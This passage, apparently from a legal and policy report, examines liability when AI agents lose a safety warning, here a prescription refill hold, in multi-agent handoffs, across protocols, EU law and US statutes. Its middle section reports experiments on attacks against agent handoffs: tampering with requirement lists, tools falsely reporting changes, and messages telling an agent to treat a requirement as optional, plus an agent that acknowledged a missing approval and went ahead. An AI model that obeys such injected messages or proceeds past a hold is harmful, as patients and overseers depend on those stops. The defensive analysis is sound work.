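Under *Webb*, a supplier that leaves the warning to its buyer must show that its reliance was reasonable. If a court applied that test to A by analogy, these figures would count against A on every factor. The injuries are serious, more than a third of the warnings don't arrive, and A has a practical way to reach the pharmacy itself. If the direct channel cost $5,000 a month, a jury could easily decide that A should have used it.

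Negligence law has a similar test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. By that measure, the direct channel is worth up to $647,800 a month. In a chain that orders office supplies, where a lost instruction wastes $50, the same channel would save about $162 a month, so relying on the ordinary handoffs would be reasonable.

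A few years ago, A could have argued more convincingly that it had no idea how unreliable its chain was. In July 2025, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues listed information loss between agents as a failure mode in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* and advised testing in stages. They dealt with agents inside one organisation, but the danger is hardly smaller when the agents belong to several. After the experiments of August 2026, a company whose agents handle prescriptions would struggle to argue that no expert could have known of the danger.

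A court should not simply apply a percentage from one of these experiments to A's chain, which may use a better model or a better form. Tests of A's own chain would be far stronger evidence. A could send 150 dummy orders with holds through the chain and count how many the pharmacy's agent stops. If the true failure rate were 2%, the chance of all 150 succeeding would be just under 5%, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the real rate is lower. A would have to count stopped orders rather than mentions of the kidney test, since a handoff can repeat the warning in a way that no longer stops the order. A would also need to repeat the trial whenever M or the pharmacy changed a model.

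The same arithmetic could help a company that gave no warning. A patient who sues M over the dose-unit error has to prove that a warning would have reached someone who could act on it. If a warning has a 90% chance of surviving each handoff, it has a 53.1% chance of surviving six but only a 47.8% chance of surviving seven. With seven handoffs, M could argue that a warning would probably have been lost, so its silence made no difference.

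It would be perverse to let a company escape liability because the chain was too unreliable to carry its warning. A court could avoid this by asking what would have happened if M had used the best practical route. If M could have reached the pharmacy through a 98% reliable channel, the length of the chain would not be an excuse.

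## Message formats that carry warnings between agents

The kidney-test note can protect the patient only if it reaches the pharmacy's agent, B, and B treats it as an order to stop. If something still goes wrong, someone must be able to prove what A sent and what B did with it. Much of this depends on the protocol, the shared rules for what a message between two systems may contain.

Two open protocols are in common use. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another, often at a different company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools, such as a database or an ordering system. Neither has a dedicated field for a warning about the current job, but developers can add one to either.

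### What Agent2Agent can carry

Google published the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, says more than 150 organisations support it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* assumes that agents cannot see each other's memory or tools. A downstream agent therefore can't look up a warning in an upstream agent's records, and the upstream agent has to send it.

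An agent that accepts work must publish an agent card, a file that describes what it does. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's required fields, which include the agent's name, description, version and skills. The skills are things the agent is "likely to succeed at", and the card has no equivalent field for things it tends to get wrong. A company could mention a known error in the description or in linked documentation, but the link is optional. B needs a card because it accepts orders. A's agent only sends orders, so A may have no card on which to warn pharmacies that its agent sometimes drops a hold.

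Companies may sign their cards, and other agents should check a card's signature before trusting the card. A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its description is accurate.

A message must contain an ID, the sender's role and content, which can be text, a file or structured data. A's agent could state the hold in the text or add its own "hold" field to the optional metadata. But under the specification, agents should ignore fields they don't recognise, so that new features don't break old software. If B's developers didn't know about A's "hold" field, B could fill the order without reporting an error.

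An extension, an agreed addition to the protocol, can solve this. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes one from the communications company Twilio that lets voice agents publish how quickly they respond. Pharmacies could agree on an extension for holds and mark it as required on their agents' cards. Their agents would then reject orders from any agent that didn't support it. A can't impose the extension on a pharmacy in the same way, because if A's agent asks for an optional extension that B lacks, B should carry on without it. A's agent therefore has to read B's card first and refuse to send the order if the extension is missing.

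B can also pause a job while it waits for information or authorization, including a human's approval. A's agent can pass B's request for approval up the chain to the doctor's practice. But B decides whether to pause. A's agent can ask B to cancel an order, but B may already have filled it.

Under the specification, "Messages MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information." An agent that loses its connection may miss status updates, and the agent doing the work decides which messages to keep in the job's history. For some updates, the receiving server must return a code confirming receipt, but it can send that code before any agent or person has read the update.

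### What the Model Context Protocol can carry

Suppose the pharmacy offers its ordering system as an MCP tool, which A's agent calls to request a refill. The tool has a name, a description and a form for the agent to fill in. It may also include four hints about its behavior, which the Model Context Protocol project explained in a March blog post (2026).

| Hint | What it tells the agent | Assumption if the hint is missing |
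| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | Whether the tool leaves everything unchanged | It may change things |
| Destructive | Whether it can destroy something, rather than only add to it | It can |
| Idempotent | Whether repeating the same call is safe | It isn't safe |
| Open-world | Whether it deals with outside systems | It does |

The assumptions are cautious, but many tools come without hints and not all software follows the assumptions strictly. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires the receiving software to treat hints as untrusted unless it trusts the server that supplied them, because a malicious tool can carry a read-only hint and still delete files. As of March, no MCP software displayed the hints when asking a person to approve an action, so A's clinician would not have seen them.

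The hints are product warnings, because they describe a tool in general and cannot include one patient's kidney test. Even the "destructive" hint fits the refill badly, since filling an order adds a record and deletes nothing. The pharmacy could honestly mark its tool as non-destructive, although nobody can undo a dose the patient has swallowed.

The tool's form is more useful. The pharmacy could make "restrictions" a compulsory field with three permitted values: "none", "pending" and "do not release". MCP servers must validate what they receive, so the tool would reject a blank. This would prevent the accident in which A left the field blank and B read it as permission. The tool could also reply by asking whether any test is outstanding. A's agent could still answer "none" by mistake.

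In the Model Context Protocol, a tool's reply can carry optional labels showing whom the content is for and how important it is. The sender rates the importance on a scale from zero to one. An interest group for the protocol is considering whether replies should also carry hints about risk.

Proving that a warning arrived would depend mainly on each company's own records. Software that calls a tool should log the call, but doesn't have to. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version phases out the protocol's built-in logging in favor of outside tools. It also removes automatic redelivery after a broken connection, so the sender must make the request again. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification allows one-way notifications, but the receiver must not reply to them. A warning that needs an acknowledgement should therefore go through a tool call, which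 returns a result.

The project advises treating the hints as information and enforcing important rules elsewhere. In the pharmacy, the dispensing system should therefore lock an order that is on hold, however B interprets the warning.

### Signing the requirements

Chen and colleagues tested a way to combine a written list of requirements with that kind of enforcement. They invented 48 office tasks, such as granting computer access or setting up a supplier. A coordinating agent read each request and briefed two workers, and another agent merged their proposals into a decision. The signed version worked as follows:

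1. The coordinating agent copied each requirement as an exact quote and translated it into a rule that code could check.
2. Ordinary code deleted any item whose quote did not appear in the request or whose rule was invalid.
3. The code signed the remaining list.
4. On receipt, code checked the signature and stopped the job if anyone had changed the list.
5. Code tested the final decision against every rule. If it broke one, the last agent got one chance to fix it before the job stopped.

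For the refill, the quote would be "no refill until the kidney test is back", and the rule could require the pharmacy's system to contain a kidney result dated after the hold. Code can check that rule, but it can't check an instruction like "take care with kidney patients". Many business requirements are closer to the second kind, which limits where this method can be used.

The main comparison was with a structured handoff that listed the requirements but had no signature or check. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the final decision broke a requirement this often:

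| Attack | Structured handoff | Signed and checked list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone rewrites the requirement in transit | 91.7% | 0% |
| A tool falsely reports that the requirement has changed | 64.6% | 14.6% |
| A message tells the last agent to treat it as optional | 52.1% | 12.5% |
| All three combined | 69.4% | 9.0% |

The zero in the first row follows from the design, because any change to the list invalidates the signature. With the same list and checks but no signature, 79.2% of decisions broke a requirement, because the code enforced the attacker's version of the list.

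For the attacks in the other two rows, checking decisions in code caught 78.7% of the first decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model with the same information caught 59.0%. The code was also much less likely to flag a good decision.

Most of the improvement came from stopping bad decisions rather than making better ones. With no attack, Qwen completed 43.8% of tasks correctly under both methods. The signed version stopped 39.6% of the time. An attacker who can alter the list can therefore still halt the work, which could leave a patient without medicine they need.

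The benefit was also narrower for two other small models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b. With no attack, they rarely broke a requirement in a structured handoff. They did so slightly more often with signed lists, because the code enforced requirements they had copied wrongly. Chen and colleagues didn't test any flagship models. For a strong model in an honest chain, a signature may add little safety, though it would still be useful as evidence.

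### When the list is wrong before anyone signs it

Signing the list did not correct errors that were already in it. When the researchers tampered with what the coordinating agent read, the agent added false requirements to the list or left real ones out. The code then signed the list anyway, and all three main models made more decisions that broke the original requirements. In the signed version, every such decision came from a list that was wrong before signing. Qwen broke no requirements when the researchers supplied a correct list.

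The refill chain can fail the same way without an attacker. If A's agent overlooks the kidney test when writing the list, A will sign an incomplete list and B will verify it successfully.

Chen and colleagues then designed an extra check to run before signing. Among other things, it looked for sentences in the request containing words such as "must" and "only", and blocked signing if the list didn't cover them. It blocked every bad decision that the tampering had caused, but also many requests that nobody had tampered with. The last three columns show what would have happened to those requests without the check.

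| Model | Harmless requests refused | Would have broken a requirement | Would have stopped or failed anyway | Would have succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 of 48 (45.8%) | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 36 (11.1%) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| gemma-4-12b | 8 of 36 (22.2%) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Only five of the 34 refusals prevented a correct result, so the check was less wasteful than it appears from the refusal rates. A person would still have to deal with each refusal, and at A's pace of 200 refills an hour, the same rates would produce between 22 and 92 an hour. The security result is also a best case, because the researchers had taken some of the check's word list from the attacks they were testing. An attacker who used different wording might get past it.

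A could reduce the risk more simply by having the doctor confirm a hold when A's agent first records it. The doctor knows whether "no refill until the kidney test is back" is right. Code can then copy the confirmed wording exactly into every later message.

### Who can make everyone use the same format

A warning format helps only if both the sender and the receiver use it, and who can require that depends on who controls the agents. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute divide systems into three tiers.

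Under **singular governance**, one organisation governs every agent. A hospital group that runs both the refill agent and the pharmacy could make the restrictions field compulsory immediately. Reid and colleagues recommend such fixed forms, which they call structured handoffs. In their example, a travel-booking agent finds the departure airport blank and asks for it instead of guessing. They also suggest logging what an agent inferred from a message as well as what it received, which would have shown that B interpreted a blank as "no restriction".

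They warn that a company can wrongly believe it is in this tier. For example, if a patient's personal assistant agent starts requesting refills, the hospital group no longer governs every agent in the system.

Under **federated governance**, several organisations follow agreed rules but none controls the whole system. A and 40 pharmacies might belong to a prescription network. A cannot rewrite B's software, but the network can require every member to support holds and suspend those that ignore them. Members' interests may conflict, since a pharmacy that earns money on each order has a reason to prefer fewer holds. The network should therefore test whether members' agents actually stop.

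In **open environments**, no central authority exists. If A's agent finds a pharmacy's agent on the public internet, A can check the pharmacy agent's card, send it a test order, and refuse to deal with it if it doesn't stop. Beyond that, A depends on public standards and the law. For prescriptions, refusing to deal with an unknown agent seems the right default.

### A warning for the refill patient

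It would usually be safest for A's agent not to send the order until the test is back. A hold is still necessary if the pharmacy already has the order, perhaps because it is one of a series of repeats. The message could look like this:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Order | Patient and prescription number |
| Danger | The usual dose may be unsafe if the patient's kidneys have weakened |
| Must work stop? | Yes: do not release |
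| Who must act | The pharmacy holds the order; the patient's doctor reviews the test |
| What ends the hold | A new kidney result and the doctor's signed approval |
| Source | "No refill until the kidney test is back", with the date of the note |
| Acknowledgement due | Within ten minutes |

These fields include the parts of a blocker that often disappeared in the handoff experiments. The stop field should accept only "yes" or "no", and the pharmacy's system should reject a blank entry. Any agent in between should forward the message unchanged, because even an accurate summary would invalidate the signature.

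The acknowledgement needs the most care. The pharmacy's dispensing system should lock the order first and then send a signed reply such as "order held at 10:03". A reply of "noted" isn't enough, because an agent in one of the handoff experiments acknowledged a missing approval and went ahead anyway. If no reply comes within ten minutes, a person at A should phone the pharmacy. When the doctor approves the refill, the system should also acknowledge the message lifting the hold, or the patient could wait for medicine that is now safe.

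The model provider, M, could use a simpler version for its dose-unit error. If it sends the warning to its 60 customers that handle prescriptions and 52 confirm that they have added a unit check, M knows which eight to call.

### What an acknowledgement would prove

No court appears to have considered an acknowledgement between AI agents, but such records could help settle several of the disputes in the refill case. If A can produce its hold and the pharmacy's "order held" reply, the pharmacy can hardly claim it got no warning. If the pharmacy released the drug that afternoon anyway, a jury would have good reason to assign it most of the fault. B is software, so its reply wouldn't prove that any pharmacist knew about the hold, but it would be strong evidence that the pharmacy should have known.

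The records could also help A if a court applied *Webb* by analogy. A could show actual reliance by proving that it waited for acknowledgements and followed up when they didn't come. A history of 300 holds that the pharmacy obeyed would help show that this reliance was reasonable. The history would count against A if the pharmacy had acknowledged all 300 holds but released 12 of those orders early.

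An acknowledgement doesn't make a bad warning adequate. Raymond Gomez read the label on the flint, but it left out what he needed to know. A signed receipt for "take care with kidney patients" would prove only that the pharmacy had received a vague warning.

Chen and colleagues' experiments used a single secret key both to sign the lists and to check them. That can reveal tampering, but it can't prove to a court which company signed, because anyone able to check the signature could also have made it. If A and the pharmacy each sign with their own private key, an outsider can check the signatures without being able to forge them. The researchers later re-signed their stored lists with separate keys, and every check gave the same result as before.

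Tools for this already exist. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes software that stores a signed receipt for each message and can later check offline whether anyone has altered it. Each receipt contains the public key for checking its signature, so A would still need separate proof that the key belonged to the pharmacy.

### Too many holds

If sending a warning takes no effort and omitting one can lead to a lawsuit, cautious companies will send too many. Suppose A sends the pharmacy 1,000 orders a day, of which 20 need a hold. If A's lawyers had it mark 400 orders as "stop", the pharmacy would face 19 unnecessary holds for every real one. Its staff would soon start clearing holds without checking the orders. Judges in the pump cases worried about overwarning for much the same reason.

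The message format can prevent some of this. It should let a sender stop an order only by naming a condition that would end the hold, such as "the kidney result is back." A general warning like "AI models can misread units" belongs in documentation that the pharmacy reads once, because nothing that happens to the order would resolve it.

The pharmacy could also track how often each sender's holds are justified, and raise the matter with A if A's share is very low. Charging A for each unnecessary hold would be a stronger deterrent, but it might also discourage A from sending a hold when it isn't sure, which is when the patient may need one most, so a regular review seems safer. Signatures help with deliberate flooding because they let the pharmacy identify and block whoever is sending false holds.

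### Do written records invite lawsuits?

A cautious lawyer might tell A not to keep any of this. In a lawsuit, the patient's side can demand A's records, and a log showing 30 holds that the pharmacy never acknowledged would look terrible if A had done nothing about them.

But A can't hide a failed handoff by keeping no log. The pharmacy has its own copy of the order, and M may have a record of both the note and the message. Without its own records, A would struggle to show that it sent a warning or relied on anyone to act on it. Special Electric had the same problem when it couldn't prove what it had told Johns-Manville. A court can also penalise a company that destroys evidence after it has reason to expect a lawsuit.

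Records do increase the risk for a company that collects warnings and ignores them. A company can address this risk by assigning someone to follow up every missing acknowledgement and log each follow-up. A log showing that A phoned the pharmacy about 29 of the 30 holds would be good evidence of reasonable care, even if the hold it missed was the patient's.

The lawyer's advice could still be profitable for a company whose handoffs fail often, since many injured patients will never find out why they were harmed, so I wouldn't leave prescription record-keeping up to each company. A pharmacy network could require its members to use signed holds and acknowledgements and to keep them for a fixed period. The records should contain only what is needed to prove the warning, because anyone who obtains them can see patients' medical details.

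## European Union law: information that must travel along the chain

A pharmacy network can require only its own members to exchange warnings. Two European Union laws apply more widely. The AI Act lists information that companies must give one another and the authorities, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The revised Product Liability Directive sets out who pays when a defective product injures someone, and it counts software as a product. Together they cover M's dose-unit error fairly well. Neither requires anyone to pass on a line such as "no refill until the kidney test is back", although the directive may make A pay for losing it.

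### Which duties apply now

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties start in stages. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the duties for "high-risk" systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The postponed duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

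| Information | From | To | Applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model documentation (Article 53) | Model provider | Companies building on the model | Since August 2025 |
| Serious incidents, most powerful models (Article 55) | Model provider | EU AI Office | Since August 2025 |
| Serious incidents, high-risk systems (Article 73) | System provider | National authorities | On paper, since August 2026 |
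| Instructions for use (Article 13) | System provider | Deployers | 2027 or 2028 |
| Corrective action (Article 20) | System provider | Distributors, deployers | 2027 or 2028 |
| Supplier information (Article 25) | Suppliers of systems, models and tools | System provider | 2027 or 2028 |
| Risks and incidents in use (Article 26) | Deployers | System provider, authorities | 2027 or 2028 |

Under the Act, a company is a provider if it develops a system or model and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority. The provider of the refill agent is therefore A, and the doctors' practices that use it are deployers.

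### What M must tell A

The most useful duty already in force is Article 53(1)(b), which has applied since 2 August 2025, along with the other duties for general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). M must give companies that want to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and must keep that information up to date. The minimum contents, set out in Annex XII, include the tasks the model is meant for, M's usage policy, how the model can work with other software, and how much text it accepts at once, but not known errors.

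M could therefore complete every line of Annex XII and still leave out the dose-unit error. The omission would probably still breach Article 53, because a tendency to misread units is a limitation, and a serious one for a company building a prescription agent. A could complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. The Commission has been able to fine those providers since August 2026.

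A company that publishes its model under a free and open-source license is exempt from this duty, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Under Article 25(4), if A's agent counts as high-risk, A and M will also have to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access M provides. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page extends this requirement to suppliers of tools and components, but not to those who publish them under an open-source license. That exception doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the publisher of an open model may need a written agreement with A even if it owes A no documentation under Article 53 and A can download the model without contacting it.

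Article 25(2) applies when someone turns a finished AI system into a high-risk one. Suppose A had built its refill service on Company G's office assistant. A would become the provider, and G would have to tell A about "known limitations and failure modes". That phrase is the closest the Act comes to the warning a supplier owes its buyer under *Webb*. But G would have no such duty if it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. A sentence in G's terms might be enough, even if G could see hundreds of customers ignoring it. *Webb* is stricter here, because a court would ask what G knew about its buyers.

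### What passes between A and its customers

Article 13 will require A to supply the practices with instructions that cover the agent's purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health. If A knows that its agent drops one hold in 200, the instructions should include that figure. If A later finds that the agent doesn't comply with the Act, Article 20 requires A to fix, withdraw or disable the agent and to tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

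Information also has to travel back up the chain. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a practice that has reason to think the agent is dangerous even when used as instructed must stop using it and tell A and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, the practice must immediately inform A, then the others. This could matter a great deal because a practice may learn that a patient has fallen ill long before A does.

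*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes these documents as a pipeline. The model's documentation feeds into the system's documentation, which feeds into the deployer's instructions, and any company in the middle must pass on the limits it receives. The pharmacy may receive A's orders all day, but it is outside this pipeline because it neither bought A's agent nor uses it, and so is not A's deployer.

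The patient gets even less information. If the patient deals directly with A's agent, Article 50 requires A to design the agent so that people know they are talking to AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* page lists AI agents among the systems this covers. The required disclosure does not include the kidney test.

### Reports to the authorities

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if someone has died. For the most urgent cases, such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but not Article 73 itself, so a provider can argue that the article does not yet cover any system. For medical devices, separate reporting rules mostly replace Article 73.

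Article 55 is in force for the most powerful models. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

Both kinds of report go to public bodies, much as under the American reporting laws, and neither article obliges the company to tell the victim. The articles would therefore do little to help an EU counterpart of Services Australia. A break-in that injured nobody and disrupted nothing would probably not even count as a serious incident.

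### Would the refill agent be high-risk?

Most of these duties depend on the answer. An agent that decides whether a patient's treatment should continue is probably medical-device software, which usually needs to be assessed by an outside body. If both are true, A's agent would be high-risk from 2 August 2028. The pharmacy's agent, B, only fills orders, so it may be ordinary business software. In that case, the Act would regulate the agent that sends the handoff but impose few requirements on the one that receives it.

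Even A might avoid the rules for some time. Under the amended Article 111, they don't apply to a system already on the market on the start date unless its design later changes significantly. If A launched its system in July 2028 and made no significant design changes, it would owe the practices no instructions under Article 13. But agents rarely go unchanged for long, and moving to a new model could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

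The amendments also require the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product-safety law already gives equal protection. The Commission can then limit the AI Act's duties for those products, including the duties in Articles 13, 20 and 25. Some of these duties might therefore never apply to a medical agent.

### Agents that meet during a job

Suppose Company C runs a coordinating agent. It picks A's agent and a pharmacy's agent that A has never dealt with, and the whole job takes four seconds. Who is the provider?

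Each company remains the provider of its own agent. The definition quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* page depends on who develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, not on contracts with the other companies. It is harder to identify who is owed the information. When company A's agent calls agent B, A is hardly using B "under its authority", so A is probably not B's deployer. B's provider would then owe A no instructions, even if B were high-risk.

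Article 25(4) might cover the gap, because it applies to services "used or integrated in" a high-risk system. But it requires a written agreement, and companies whose agents have just met don't have one. On a strict reading, A's agent would have to refuse any partner whose company had not signed one. The two agents could perhaps exchange standard terms at the start of the job, since companies already make contracts through software. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether that would satisfy the article.

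C could become a provider too. Article 25(1)(c) applies to anyone who changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Giving a general office assistant the job of approving refills might qualify, even if C's coordinator did it and nobody at C made the decision. Holding C responsible seems fair, for the same reason that C should warn about the combinations its coordinator picks.

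The legislators did not address any of this in 2026. Their amendments mention agentic AI only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, under "other emerging AI technologies".

### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, lets injured people claim compensation without proving carelessness. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by one day. Most agents now in use are older, so the 1985 rules will govern each one until someone substantially modifies it.

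Software is a product under the directive, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. This settles much of what American courts were still arguing about in *Garcia*. M's model and A's agent are therefore both products. A company that develops software for its own use is also a manufacturer, so the pharmacy is a manufacturer if it built B itself.

Information, however, is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken this view in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

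A could therefore argue again that the patient is only complaining about words. But under the directive, AI systems are products and software can cause damage when it runs, so a claim over the software that wrote the handoff looks strong.

### Which losses it covers

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Covered? |
| --- | --- |
| The refill patient's injury | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm |
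| Personal files that a coding agent deletes | Yes, but there may be nothing to claim if the owner can restore them for free |
| Work files that it deletes | No |
| A company's payment to a fraudster after a handoff loses a line | No |
| A leak of the patient's records | Not by itself |

People and companies can still sue for the excluded losses under other national laws.

### A warning does not cure a defect

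A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, foreseeable uses and the needs of the people the product is meant for. Warnings are therefore relevant, but according to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

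Suppose A tells every pharmacy that its agent drops one hold in 200. In an American failure-to-warn case, that notice might be A's best defense. Under the directive, the court would still ask whether people may expect a prescription agent not to lose holds, particularly when a compulsory form field could prevent many of the losses. (An American patient could raise a similar point by claiming a design defect.)

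M would also lose the defense from *Webb*, because the directive's list of defenses doesn't include having warned an expert buyer. A warning to A could still help M indirectly, because a component maker is not liable if the fault lies in the design of the finished product. If M had told A never to use the model for doses without a unit check, and A left the check out, M could argue that A's design was to blame.

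### Components and the blank field

Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a finished product liable for a defective component that was integrated or connected under its control. The component's maker is liable too if the component made the product defective. For the dose-unit error, the patient could therefore sue both A and M. The American component parts rule also makes a supplier liable when its own part is defective, so the two systems largely agree on this point.

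They differ more over the blank field, where both agents worked as specified. Article 7 requires courts to consider how other products that people can be expected to use with a product could foreseeably affect it. This fits B best, because it was foreseeable that another company's agent would send B an incomplete order, and B responded by releasing the drug. It fits A's agent less well, because the blank affected B and not A's agent. A court could still count the blank against A, since it must consider all the circumstances.

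A would also be liable for defects in B if the connection between them was within A's control. This includes connections that A makes, authorises or consents to. The preamble adds that a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a connection. If C's coordinator joined the two agents, A would probably not be liable for B. If A's agent searched for a pharmacy and connected to B, the patient could argue that A made the connection, because A's software did. No court appears to have ruled on this. A broad reading of the exception would give companies a reason to keep their arrangements with other agents as loose as possible.

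### Proving the claim

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 ease this burden. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order A to disclose relevant evidence, including the record of the handoff. If A refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective, unless A proves otherwise.

The same presumption applies if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. One example in the preamble is a product that lacks legally required logging. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but that duty is among those postponed. Before August 2028, the patient therefore probably couldn't use the AI Act to invoke the presumption over A's missing logs.

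An obvious malfunction also creates a presumption of defect, and a dose a thousand times too large seems to be an obvious malfunction. The lost kidney-test line is less obvious, so the patient might rely on Article 10(4) instead. It helps claimants for whom technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage. They need to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works.

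In an American warning case, M could use the handoff experiments to argue that its warning would probably have been lost over seven unreliable handoffs anyway. The directive also lets the patient avoid this argument by claiming that the model itself was defective, because that claim doesn't depend on whether a warning would have arrived.

### Late discoveries and missing updates

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11 removes this defense if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. M controls its model as long as M can update it. If a new version introduces the dose-unit error in March, M can't escape liability by showing that the model was fine when A bought it.

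The directive doesn't require M to issue updates. But if M could have fixed the model, emailing customers about the error might not protect M under the directive, even though it could satisfy the American duty to warn after a sale.

Article 11 also excuses a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. As under California's similar rule, this defense might help A but not M, which has the test results. Member states may withdraw the defense for particular kinds of product.

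### Who pays in the end

Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. Suppose again that the loss is €100,000, the patient was 10% at fault for ignoring the reminders, and A is bankrupt. If B was also defective and the pharmacy built it, the patient could collect up to €90,000 from the pharmacy. The pharmacy could then pursue A under national law, though A would have little money to pay it. M would owe nothing for the kidney-test line if its model worked properly.

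No contract can limit what the patient recovers. Companies may agree among themselves who bears the loss, within limits set by national law. The directive allows a manufacturer to waive its claim against a small software supplier. If a hospital software company built a ten-person startup's agent into its product, it could promise not to seek repayment from the startup, but the patient could still sue either company.

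The practices that only use A's agent are not on the directive's list of liable companies, so a patient who thinks a practice was careless must rely on national negligence or contract law.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* page. A directive does not directly bind private companies, so the patient could not sue A under the directive in a country that misses the deadline. The courts there would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and the patient might have a claim against the state for the delay.

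In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The presumption about failures could have helped someone harmed by a missing warning. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

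The withdrawal matters most for claims that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, such as a patient's claim against a careless medical practice or a company's claim for money sent to a fraudster. Those claimants depend on 27 national legal systems, with no common rules to help them prove what happened inside the software.

### Are fixed duties better than lawsuits?

The best argument for fixed duties is that they apply before anyone is hurt. Article 53 obliges M to describe its model's limits before A builds anything, whereas a lawsuit must wait until a patient has been injured and has worked out what went wrong. M also knows in advance what it must do, which answers Justice Gorsuch's complaint about duties that companies discover only in court. A regulator can also act when the only loss is money. Teichmann would give each company the duties that match what it controls and can foresee,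 with model makers documenting their models and deployers supervising how people use them. That division works well for the dose-unit error.

The Act mostly expects a known supplier to send a document to a known customer, which works less well when the chain keeps changing. *How to Allocate Responsibility Along the AI Value Chain* describes AI systems as "rarely static" and as combining inputs from several companies. If a coordinator chooses new partners for every job, A may have nobody to ask for documentation and no time to read it.

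Fixed duties also depend on officials finishing the details. Legislators delayed the high-risk rules because the standards were late. The liability directive needed no such standards and kept its original timetable.

The more basic limit is that the Act's duties concern warnings about products rather than individual tasks. A could send every practice perfect instructions and still fail to pass on one patient's kidney test. Deployers of high-risk systems must ensure that the input data they control is relevant, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring task warnings, but a pharmacy doesn't control what A's agent leaves out of an order. Liability deals with that omission better because a court can examine the failed handoff even if no one listed its contents in advance.

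The AI Office could narrow the gap without new legislation. Article 25(4) lets it publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. Those terms could require each side's agent to forward holds unchanged, reject blank safety fields and confirm that it has stopped the job. They would bind only companies that adopted them, but A could limit its orders to companies that did.

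## United States statutes and bills: reports to the state and notices to deployers

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. A few states have passed laws, and members of Congress have proposed several more. These laws and bills differ in whom they require a company to notify.

| Measure | Who must hear | About what | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
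| Colorado SB 24-205 | Known deployers and the attorney general | Newly found discrimination | 90 days | Repealed before it started |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The person affected | An automated decision that went against them | 30 days | Starts January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | A state office | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | A state office | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Starts January 2027 |
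| California AB 316 | Nobody | – | – | In force |
| AI LEAD Act | Users | Foreseeable risks | None fixed | Bill |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Nobody | – | – | Bill |

None of them requires A to pass on the kidney-test note.

### Colorado's notice to deployers

Colorado came closest to requiring the product warnings that M and A might owe. SB 24-205, passed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, which help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or health care. The developer of such a system had to give deployers documentation that included the system's known and foreseeable limitations. If the developer later found that the system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

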